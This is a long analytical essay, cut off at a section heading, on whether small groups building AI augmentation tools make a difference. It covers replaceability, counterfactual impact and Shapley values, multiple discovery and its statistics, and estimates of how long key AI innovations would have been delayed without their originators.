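AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. In 2020 its second version came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments for many proteins. That version learned from about 170,000 known structures, but its designers also built in knowledge of geometry and of how related proteins evolve. General language models have not made AlphaFold redundant. An AI agent that needs a protein's shape can run it, just as a biologist can.

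The example fits Sutton's lesson better than it may seem, since AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped some of the built-in geometry and predicted the positions of atoms more directly. Its method became more general, though it remained specialised in its subject. A small actor would find this hard to repeat, because DeepMind had a large company's computing power and a public collection of structures that biologists had spent 50 years assembling. But a small group may be able to contribute by assembling a similar collection for a question few others are working on.

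### Doubts about the general models themselves

Sutton thinks his lesson applies to today's language models too. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use huge amounts of computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. In his view, a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and it does not keep learning from its work.

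Laboratories have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which comes closer to what Sutton wants. Astra also worked out unfamiliar games by playing them, although it kept notes rather than changing its parameters. If he is right, the frontier laboratories could lose their lead to a different kind of system. That would not help a small company whose tool depends on a language model, unless the company could switch to the new kind.

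A team can also fail because it built the right product too early. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often correctly predict which products will be possible and wanted, but rarely when. The first companies to try an idea go bankrupt, and a later one succeeds with much the same idea once the parts are good and cheap enough. For example, a team that spent 2024 writing elaborate rules to keep an early model from losing track of a long debate may have had the right product two years early.

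Gwern suggests making repeated attempts and spreading the bets rather than waiting, because nobody knows when the time has come. The team in the example could keep its test debates and its contacts with councils, and try the simplest version of the tool again whenever a new model comes out.

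## Replaceability: how much would have happened anyway

Even a tool that outlives the next general model may add little if, as premise 5 of the sceptical case holds, others would soon have built it anyway. Testing this for a particular project means estimating its counterfactual impact:

impact = V(world with the action) − V(world without it)

V is whatever the evaluator cares about, such as lives saved or the number of years town councils have a working deliberation tool. We see only one of the two worlds and have to guess at the other. Much of the writing on how to guess well is about choosing a career, but most of it also applies to projects and grants.

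### The surgeon and her replacement

In its early years, 80,000 Hours explained replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She appears to save 100 lives, but if she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a post where her replacement would have saved nine, so her impact is one life a week.

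80,000 Hours sometimes went further and suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero. In 2015, 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* corrected this. Employers often can't find anyone else suitable at the salary they offer, so the post may stay empty. The person they hire is their top choice and may be much better than the runner-up. And the runner-up goes and does something useful elsewhere. We can put these corrections into a formula:

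impact = D − p × (R − F)

D is what the person achieves in the job, and p is the probability that somebody else would otherwise have filled it. R is what that replacement would have achieved there, and F is what the replacement achieves elsewhere instead. Suppose the hospital had an 80% chance of finding another surgeon, who would have saved 90 patients there but now saves 30 in another town. The surgeon's impact is then 100 − 0.8 × (90 − 30), or 52 lives. The impact falls to zero only if the hospital was certain to find a replacement who would have been just as good and now does nothing of value.

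F can be larger than it looks. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* (Kirsten, 2021) describes a software developer who takes a job at one charity, which frees the runner-up to join a second charity that would otherwise have hired someone weaker. That weaker developer goes to a third charity and improves it too. But this assumes that everyone in the chain wants much the same thing. An engineer turned down by a company that makes augmentation tools may go and build autonomous agents. A funder who thinks agents do harm should then count F as negative, and hiring someone only slightly better than the runner-up could do more harm than good.

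80,000 Hours apologised for the simple version of the replaceability argument, which it feared had discouraged people from joining high-impact organisations, including its own. A funder who rejects every project that someone else might have done makes the same mistake.

### One more worker in the market

Nobody can follow a chain of displaced workers to its end. In 2013 Paul Christiano, now known for his AI safety research, suggested looking at the labour market as a whole. If the market uses people fairly efficiently both with and without the newcomer, it hardly matters which job the newcomer takes, because the effect is about the same as if they did the best-rewarded work still available to someone with those skills.

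Christiano then qualified this, because people don't choose jobs for money alone. Someone who takes a job for the good it does slightly changes what work the labour force is willing to do, and therefore which jobs get done. An engineer who refuses on principle to work for a company that builds AI agents has a tiny effect in the direction she wanted, because she makes engineers for that work scarcer and more expensive.

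*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014) uses the standard model of supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs of one kind exist after one more person becomes willing to do them. The newcomer pushes the wage down slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave for other occupations. Let d be the number of jobs employers add, and s the number of existing workers who leave, for each dollar the wage falls. The wage falls by 1/(s + d) dollars, which is just enough to make room for the newcomer, and employment rises by d/(s + d).

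Economists usually measure these responses as elasticities, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Supply and demand meet at the same wage and the same number of jobs, so the fraction keeps its form:

extra jobs = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_d is the elasticity of demand for workers, ignoring its minus sign, and e_s is the elasticity of supply. If the two are equal, one more willing worker adds half a job. If demand is three times as elastic as supply, the worker adds three quarters of a job, and if supply is three times as elastic as demand, a quarter. These are averages, since most firms don't react to one more applicant, but occasionally a firm makes an extra hire because of one.

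| Kind of work | Extra jobs per willing worker | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of licences | About 0 | The cap limits entry, whatever the wage |
| Banking and consulting | Below 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Charities | 0.5 to 1 | Workers care about the cause and stay when pay falls |
| Very specialised posts | Close to 1 | Employers can't find enough suitable people |

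80,000 Hours offers these values as tentative, and little data supports them. One study of nurses estimated the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, but a later study put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, the earlier estimate would give 0.21 to 0.43 extra jobs and the later one 0.91. The model also treats all workers as equally good, and it counts jobs rather than what people achieve in them.

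Some employers may not fit the model at all. Kuhn claims in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone who is good enough, so each person who joins adds a whole job. A commenter who signs as Paul, evidently Christiano, replied that firms set that standard partly by how crowded their field is, so each new hire raises it a little and somebody else misses out.

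Small groups that build augmentation tools probably have some very specialised posts. Few people can both train a model and run a meeting between angry neighbours, so a group that loses such a person may not find another. Premise 5 is more plausible for a programmer who builds the group's website.

### Grants that displace, attract or add money

The EA Forum's *Replaceability*, an entry in a guide to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources), extends the idea to donations, where the question is whether another donor would have filled the gap. A grant can displace another funder's money, attract it, or pay for something that nobody else would have supported.

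Let G be the size of the grant and Δ the resulting change in another funder's spending on the project, which is negative if the grant displaces money. Let u be the value of that funder's dollar in its next-best use, relative to a dollar spent on the project. The impact, measured in dollars of direct spending on the project, is:

impact = G + Δ × (1 − u)

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives two examples with invented figures. In the first, a charity spends $1 million on bednets and attracts another $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable. The charity's impact is worth $1.2 million of bednets. In the second, the charity's $1 million displaces $500,000 that the British government's aid department would have spent on bednets. The department spends that money on something half as valuable instead, so the charity's impact is worth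 $750,000 of bednets.

The table applies the formula to a $100,000 grant for an augmentation tool, again with invented figures.

| What the other funder does | Impact of the grant |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since it would never have paid for the tool | $100,000 |
| Adds $40,000 that it would have spent on something half as good | $120,000 |
| Adds $40,000 that it would have spent on something twice as good | $60,000 |
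| Withdraws $100,000 and spends it on something equally good | $100,000 |
| Withdraws $100,000 and spends it on something half as good | $50,000 |
| Withdraws $100,000 and never spends it | $0 |
| Withdraws $100,000 and pays for something harmful (u = −0.5) | −$50,000 |

Displacing a foundation with similar aims may therefore lose very little impact, because the foundation will probably fund another project that is nearly as good. Displacing a venture capitalist is riskier, since the investor may put the money into a company that builds agents. For the same reason, drawing $40,000 away from such a company would raise the impact of the grant to $160,000. The Future of Life Foundation had its fellows present their prototypes to possible funders, so it was at least trying to attract money.

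Premise 5 is strongest for tools that investors would gladly fund. A small funder is less replaceable where nobody can charge for the result, as with a public set of test cases for deliberation tools. But some projects go unfunded because they are bad, so the absence of other funders is not enough to justify a grant. A funder can at least ask other funders what they would do if the grant fell through, much as 80,000 Hours advises job applicants to ask an employer what it would do without them.

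### Two groups and one result

Counterfactual impact gives odd results when several actors could do the same thing. Suppose two nonprofits each publish a test of how well AI systems advise people. Either test alone would provide 100 units of value, and the second adds nothing. If either nonprofit had done nothing, the other's test would still have existed, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. Yet if neither had acted, there would have been no test. The figure of 0 assumes that the tests came out at the same time. If one had come out a year later, the earlier nonprofit's impact would include that year of use.

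The reverse happens if the test needs both groups, say one to write the questions and one to recruit the participants. Each group then has an impact of 100, though the test is worth only 100 in total. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends this way of counting with the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for them are each responsible for the win, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. This is consistent as long as nobody treats the three impacts as shares that must add up to the value of the win.

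The Shapley value, a measure from the theory of cooperative games, does divide the total into slices. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe it as each participant's expected contribution if everyone joins in a random order. In symbols, for n participants:

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B + i) − v(B)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. B is the set of participants who join before i in a given order, and v is the value a set of participants would produce by themselves.

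A nonprofit's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could join. With two nonprofits, there are two orders. If either could run the test alone, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds 0, so each averages 50. If the test needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 100, so each again averages 50. Shapley values always add up to the total, and equal contributors get equal values. But a funder who knew only that a nonprofit's Shapley value was 50 could not tell whether the test would have failed without it or gone ahead unchanged.

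Dividing credit equally among everyone who helps can lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed this with two rescue cases, which Carter's *Dilemmas* retells. In one, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. Four other people are available, and you could save ten people elsewhere. If you joined the four, your equal share of the credit would be 100/5, or 20 lives, which sounds better than ten. But the four can save all the miners without you, so if you join them, the ten die and nobody extra survives.

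In the other case, the rescue of a hundred people needs you and three others, and you could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Equal division would credit you with only 25 lives for joining the rescue, but leaving would save fifty people and let a hundred die. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer in both cases. The Shapley value gives the same misleading shares as equal division if you count only the rescue on the platform. You can avoid the mistake by treating the others' choices as fixed and asking what you would add, but that is counterfactual reasoning.

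Counterfactual reasoning can fail when nobody's choice is settled yet. In one of Sempere's examples, each of twenty people can either be an indispensable part of a project worth 100 or do something worth 10 alone. If each person maximizes counterfactual impact, they all join the project and produce 100 in total. If they compare Shapley values, each gets 5 for joining the project and 10 for working alone, so they work separately and produce 200. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to count in cooperation, which seems too strong given Parfit's cases.

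A group that can coordinate should compare the total gain from each joint plan. Suppose each of the two nonprofits would spend 20 to produce the test worth 100. The net gain is 80 if one of them builds it and 60 if both do. If each expects the other to build it, each estimates its own impact at 0 and neither builds it. If each uses its Shapley value of 50 instead, both build it. To get 80, they have to agree on which of them will build it. Duplication can still be worthwhile when success is uncertain. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, one attempt would yield 50 − 20 = 30 on average, and two would yield 75 − 40 = 35.

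Counterfactual impact suits a single actor who can predict what the others will do. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit or prize money afterwards. According to the EA Forum's *Shapley values*, it helps to prevent double counting, as when several funders each claim the whole of one success. It also gives some credit to those who create opportunities for others. Sempere calculates that if an organisation creates a job worth 100 and any of three otherwise idle people could fill it, the organisation gets 75 and each person gets 8.33.

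Calculating a Shapley value requires knowing what every possible combination of participants would have achieved. With ten participants there are 1,024 combinations, counting the empty one. Côté and Steuwer argue that donors to aid and development projects never have this much information. They also warn against judging the next donation by the results of the last one, because some benefits appear only after enough contributions. One farmer can't shift a heavy block of hardened magma, but two can, and someone who saw only the first farmer fail might never hire a second. A standard for tracing claims to their sources might likewise achieve almost nothing with five newspapers and a great deal with fifty, so an evaluator who stopped after the fifth would think every grant had failed.

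### "Someone else will do it" as an excuse

Replaceability can also seem to excuse harm, since somebody else would have done the same. MacAskill defends a limited version of this argument. In his example, a graduate called Sophie could work for a petrochemical company and donate much of her salary. If she refused the job, someone else would take it, so she makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. The replacement would probably donate much less. He does not extend this defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man.

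80,000 Hours admitted that it once used its simple view of replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It now rejects that defence in most cases. If a replacement would have done half the harm, the other half still counts, and it is large when the total harm is great. It adds that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim a moment earlier. Most moral theories imply this, except those that judge acts only by outcomes. Even someone who looks only at outcomes has to consider that a harmful job can damage a person's character and encourage others to follow.

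The excuse is least convincing when everyone involved can use it. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and together cause 10 million units of damage. Each can correctly say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, so none of them is assigned any of it under counterfactual impact. The Shapley value assigns each of them a million units. Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own effects are neutral. It is difficult to decide which acts belong to the set, and Petersson argues that something other than the size of each contribution has to determine this.

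The excuse that others would do it anyway can also become true because people believe it. Suppose all ten would prefer that nobody released the model, and each releases it only because the others seem about to. If they trusted one another to hold back, nobody would release it. Amodei's call for AI companies to coordinate their pace assumes something similar about the frontier laboratories. Coordination would fail if even one company wanted to go ahead, could do so alone, and no law could stop it.

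### Applying the argument to Mechanize

Barnett and colleagues use replaceability to dismiss the choice between building agents and building tools. They argue that because somebody will build the agents, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

If that is right, Mechanize is replaceable too. If it closed, the laboratories would presumably buy their training environments from another startup or build more themselves. An engineer who answers the advertisement at the end of the essay is also replaceable, because another engineer could take the job and another company could do the work. Anyone who uses premise 5 to argue that a nonprofit with four employees makes no difference should say the same about Mechanize and its recruits.

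The best answer available to Barnett and colleagues is that speed has value even if the outcome is fixed, which also answers Drago's charge of inconsistency. Suppose the medical cures they expect from full automation would save 10 million lives a year, and Mechanize brought them forward by one day. That would save about 27,000 people, even though somebody else would have reached the same point a day later.

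This is a good answer, but anyone who gives it must drop the claim that replaceable work makes no difference. A company can hasten automation only if others would not have fully made up for its absence. Niche builders can then hasten the tools they build too, unless there is some reason others would fully make up for their absence. If a group releases a good forecasting tool a year earlier than another group would have, its users get a year of better forecasts, even if agents eventually displace the tool.

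The answer also makes Mechanize responsible for harm that its work brings sooner, such as lost wages. The company can't take credit for speeding up cures and then say that the job losses would have happened anyway.

An extra person usually speeds up a crowded field less than an empty one. Suppose 10,000 engineers would need five years to automate most office work, 20 would need five years to build a good forecasting tool, and the work divides evenly among them. One more engineer would bring automation forward by about 4.4 hours and the tool by about 87 days. Barnett and colleagues could reply that bringing full automation forward by a day is worth far more than doing the same for a forecasting tool. For the engineer to do as much good in the larger group, it would have to be worth about 476 times as much. Barnett and colleagues may well think it is, but whether they are right depends on the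 size of the benefits and the number of people already at work, not on whether automation is inevitable.

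## Multiple discovery and how long an innovation would have been delayed

Premise 5 of the sceptical case leaves open how soon others would have built a tool that lasts. The usual evidence that they would have built it soon is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. A funder needs to know the counterfactual lag, which is how much later an innovation would have arrived if its originator had not produced it.

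### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues give examples of multiple discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

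The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in their 1922 article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected 264 cases, proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). In his view, singletons, discoveries that people make only once, need a special explanation, rather than multiples. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished when he died in 1810, and later scientists made the same discoveries independently.

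Two years later, Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) added a condition that people who cite him tend to leave out. A discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people work on the problem, and nobody knows how many are enough. Historians record the scientists who succeeded but seldom those who tried and failed. He warned that if funders avoid duplication by giving only one grant per problem, the discovery may not come in the period they care about.

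### Chance, and the discoveries nobody makes

Multiples may also be partly a matter of luck. The psychologist Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarises his tests of a model in which each possible discovery has some average number of independent discoverers, μ, and the actual number varies by chance. The probability of exactly k discoverers then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

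If μ is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Simonton found that this kind of model predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple on the older lists. In a later test on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance was a better explanation than either the spirit of the age or individual genius. He estimated that people miss more than a third of possible discoveries, and that these "nulltons" outnumber the multiples.

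Nobody can directly count nulltons, the discoveries that nobody made. Simonton ran six simulations with different assumptions, for example about whether scientists hear of one another's failures. All six produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of nulltons. So even a perfect list of multiples would not show how often, when one person fails to have an idea, nobody else has it either.

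### How often researchers duplicate one another

People who compile lists of multiple discoveries look for famous successes with several claimants. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists prove multiple discovery is possible but not that it is common. He reviews studies that start from a whole field or archive instead.

| What researchers counted | Period | Result |
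|---|---|---|
| Scientists who said somebody had already anticipated their current project | 1966 | 1.2% of 1,947, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Proteins whose structure more than one team worked out independently | 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 2007–2011 | 197 of 3,488, or 5.6% |
| Pairs of biomedical papers that others repeatedly cite together for one finding | Not given | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers |
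| Patent disputes over who invented something first | 1998–2014 | 1,329 disputes, against 6.3 million patents |

The protein study, by Hill and Stein, is probably the most reliable. Biologists deposit a finished structure in a shared archive before they publish it, and the archive usually keeps it confidential until then, so the archive has a record of a second team's work even if another team publishes first. The figure for technical terms is probably too high, because one author may have written several of the papers. Papers had to meet strict conditions to count as biomedical pairs, so that figure is probably too low.

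Clancy then considers a researcher who drops a project. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the same idea each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. But important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that central ideas depend much less on any one researcher than minor ones do. The discoveries most likely to be delayed are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, since few others are looking for them.

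Wars and closed borders offer another test. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. A determinist can point out that American mathematics as a whole changed little when Soviet work became available, perhaps because Americans had already found the most important results.

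### Forty million papers

The largest recent study reaches a conclusion closer to Merton's. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced an older one. They used a measure called the disruption index:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. A high D means that later researchers cite the article instead of the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 articles with D above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They treated articles with the same most-cited reference as multiples.

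Li and colleagues found that a few old papers had far more successors than a Poisson distribution would predict. The number of discoverers had the same long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's longer list of 1,434 cases and in the protein archive. This conflicts with Simonton's reading of partly the same data. We would expect this long tail if a few problems attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, which would support Clancy's view. Li and colleagues infer instead that breakthroughs are inevitable, although they accept that funding affects how and when breakthroughs come.

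The inference is too strong, because the method does not check whether the discoveries were independent. Two articles can displace the same predecessor even if the later one builds on the earlier. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, where an article by Watson and Crick and another by Franklin and Gosling both replaced an incorrect three-strand model. But Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's measurements. The method also does not establish that two articles made the same discovery. Li and colleagues found that an article and its most-cited reference shared a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but a field can be as broad as molecular biology.

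The study also provides little evidence about AI. It leaves out conference papers, where much AI research appears. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a D of only 0.03.

### What counts as the same, and what counts as single

The aluminium process is a convincing multiple because Hall and Héroult used the same chemicals in the same way. The light bulb is less convincing because inventors in America, Britain and Russia all have a claim to it only if we ignore differences between their bulbs. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a similar complaint from critics that some cases, examined closely, fit the idea of a multiple better than others. The critics also object that the idea leaves singletons unexplained.

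However, we can't tell whether anyone else could have made a singleton discovery, because once it is public, the people most able to make it again read about it and work on something else. As Clancy notes, inventors have good reason to search existing patents before they start.

The best evidence of how long an innovation would have been delayed comes from discoveries that were overlooked at first. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 to almost no response, and several botanists arrived at them again in 1900. Without Mendel, biologists would probably still have had the laws by about 1900. But others took 34 years to find them, even though Mendel, a monk, had been able to do so by growing pea plants.

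### From rivals to years of delay

We can estimate the lag from the number of rivals and how quickly each would succeed. Suppose that rivals would find an idea at a combined rate of λ a year, so that the chance of success in any short period dt is λ dt. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is then e^(−λt). Adding up this chance over all future time gives the expected delay:

expected delay = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ

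If n equally good teams work independently, each at a rate r, then λ = nr and the expected delay is 1/(nr).

| Rivals at work | λ | Expected delay | Chance that nobody has found it after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, each at 20% a year | 2 | 6 months | Under 0.01% |
| Three teams, each at 20% a year | 0.6 | 20 months | 5% |
| One team at 20% a year | 0.2 | 5 years | 37% |
| One team at 2.5% a year | 0.025 | 40 years | 88% |

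The lag is therefore shorter when more people are working on a problem. Merton thought that a genius's discoveries would eventually be made without the genius, but that it would take several other scientists to make them all. In the formula, a genius has the rate of several ordinary scientists, so the lag depends on the rivals' ability as well as their number.

A funder who is unsure how many rival teams there are should average the delays, not the rates. If ten teams (a six-month delay) and one team (a five-year delay) are equally likely, the expected delay is two years and nine months. Averaging the rates first would give only 11 months. A modest chance that nobody else is working on a problem can account for most of the expected delay.

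The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, which is seldom true. If a tool needs a model that does not exist yet, λ is close to zero until the model appears and may then jump. Better general models probably raise λ for all kinds of software, because a programmer can now try in a weekend what once took a team months. They are less help with work such as collecting ten years of a council's records or earning the trust of its members.

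Lists of multiples consist largely of discoveries for which λ was high, since otherwise there would have been no second discoverer. They are good evidence that someone else would soon have invented the telephone, but poor evidence about whether someone else would soon build a tool that only two people in the world are working on. Neglected work isn't necessarily valuable, though, because other engineers may have ignored a tool for good reason. Small actors also face a difficulty that follows from Clancy's argument. If everyone can see that an idea is important, others are probably pursuing it already, so a funder looking for innovations that would otherwise be long delayed has to see value that others have missed or cannot profit from.

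Funders can also reduce λ to zero if each leaves a project to the others. Merton adds that duplication is useful even after the first success, because scientists often overlook a new finding and a second discovery gives them another chance to notice it.

### Six AI innovations

AI research has no archive like the one for proteins, so we have to estimate its lags from dates. If two groups work independently and one finishes four months after the other, the lag is four months. But a rival that has seen the original knows that the idea works, so it probably finishes sooner than it would have alone, and the gap between the dates is usually a minimum for the lag.

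Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each parameter in a network contributed to an error, is the clearest example of multiple discovery. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general mathematical method in 1970. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 thesis and had applied it to neural networks by 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions in 1985. The 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous. The idea would not have been delayed without that paper, because others had already published it. But most researchers had ignored it until then, and they might have ignored it for longer if the paper had been less persuasive.

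Attention lets a network give more weight to the words that matter most for its current step. Alex Graves used an early form in 2013 to generate handwriting. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio applied the idea to translation in September 2014, and in October groups at Facebook and DeepMind published networks that used a similar method to look things up in a memory. Without the translation work, attention would probably have been delayed by a matter of months.

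The transformer is harder to judge. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, showed that a translation network could rely on attention instead of word-by-word processing, which made training much faster. A month earlier, Facebook researchers had published a different solution to the same problem, a fast translation network that used convolution. After June nobody needed to invent the transformer again, so we can't verify whether it was a singleton. We can only guess how long it would have been delayed, but one to three years seems reasonable because the parts were available and strong rivals were at work.

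We can estimate how much later language models would have reached GPT-3's size without OpenAI by extending the earlier trend in model size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and a Microsoft model had 17 billion a year later. At that pace somebody would have reached 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, in early 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, which suggests a delay of about nine months without it. Huawei and Naver announced models of roughly that size in spring 2021, but they had seen GPT-3. Nine months may be too short, because GPT-2 was also OpenAI's work and probably encouraged the others. Researchers at Baidu had reported in December 2017 that networks improve predictably with more data, so the idea of scaling was not OpenAI's alone, but for a time few organisations were willing to bet large sums on it.

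Several groups worked independently on learning from human feedback. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone were training programs on people's ratings by 2009, and other researchers had used comparisons between two behaviours by 2011. In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI applied the method to a model that follows instructions in early 2022, and Anthropic described a similar assistant that April. Although these two models look like near-duplicates, they are weak evidence of how quickly unconnected researchers would have found the method, because Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and took his experience with him. How long it would have taken such researchers remains unclear.

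With reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, we can partly distinguish independent discovery from imitation. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning but hid the model's full reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025.

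Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning method in February 2024, seven months before o1. But o1 had shown that a large effort of this kind would pay off, and OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. The ten weeks are therefore best read as a minimum for the delay. The speed at which open models match closed ones does not measure this delay, because a company can quickly reproduce something it would have been slow to think of.

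### Did anyone bring AI forward?

Barnett and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a quick invention because, by their estimate, OpenAI trained it only two years after enough computing power existed. But replaceability depends on the counterfactual lag, which is how much later another company would have built a comparable model without OpenAI. Google announced its first comparable model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had GPT-4 as a target and might have taken longer without it, so the lag was probably at least nine months.

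The supply of computing power also depended on earlier choices. Nvidia sold so many chips for AI by 2020 partly because researchers had shown in the previous decade what neural networks could do with them. If those results had come later, the chips would probably have come later too. Barnett and colleagues can correctly reply that demand for video games would have led to faster chips anyway, but that demand would not have filled data centres with them.

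Drago takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that publishing the transformer did not maximise Google's profit, that OpenAI's first donors expected no return, and that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He believes these choices have brought us decades closer to general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. As evidence, he says experts' estimates of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

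Those estimates would also have shrunk if progress had been inevitable and the experts had failed to see it coming. Under the formula, one choice could have brought AI forward by 20 years only if rivals had a combined rate of 5% a year, or half a percent each for ten capable teams. Such a low rate is hard to believe for the transformer, given how close Facebook was to the same goal. It is also hard to believe for ChatGPT, since Google had demonstrated its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 and Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

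A smaller version of Drago's claim is quite plausible. If progress depends on several innovations that must come in sequence, their delays can add up, so four delays of nine months would make three years. Google's decision to publish probably also mattered more than the invention, because secrecy would have forced every other company to find the design on its own. Even if another chatbot would have become popular within a year of ChatGPT, a year is a long time in a field that changes this fast.

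The founding of OpenAI may be Drago's best example. In 2015 few organisations were trying to build general intelligence, and fewer still would have spent heavily on ever larger language models a few years later, so λ was low. Donors pledged a billion dollars, though OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations. Few donors can give that much, but it is far less than a frontier laboratory now spends in a year. The same sum would make very little difference to the timing today, when some of the richest companies are working on the same problem.

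## What an earlier arrival is worth

An innovation that arrives a year early may change a great deal or nothing, depending on what happens in that year. So a funder who accepts premise 5 and expects somebody else to build the same tool within months may still have good reason to pay for it now. People made this argument about other technologies long before they applied it to augmentation tools.

### Changing the order

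In *Existential Risks*, a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He called for differential technological development, or trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, governments could promote vaccines and delay biological weapons. He also thought intelligence augmentation was worth promoting because it could help against many dangers at once. He added that how much "we" can do depends on who "we" are, which is an important qualification for small organizations.

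In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose changing the relative timing of two technologies when one makes the other less dangerous. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in his own chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as when engineers fit nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm without modifying the dangerous technology, and a substitute, such as solar power, does the same job with less risk. An augmentation tool could be a substitute for an autonomous agent if it gets the same work done with a person in charge. It could also be a defence if, for example, it helps readers spot false claims that agents produce.

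All of this is compatible with determinism about the long run. Sandberg takes seriously the conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important technological capability unless research stops, but argues that the order can still matter. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

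Differential development isn't tied to any particular technology. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to come before advanced nanotechnology so that it could help people survive nanotechnology. Drago points out that Mechanize is also practising differential development, because it is trying to speed up full automation so that it arrives before any tools that could compete with it.

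### Forethought's case for building some tools first

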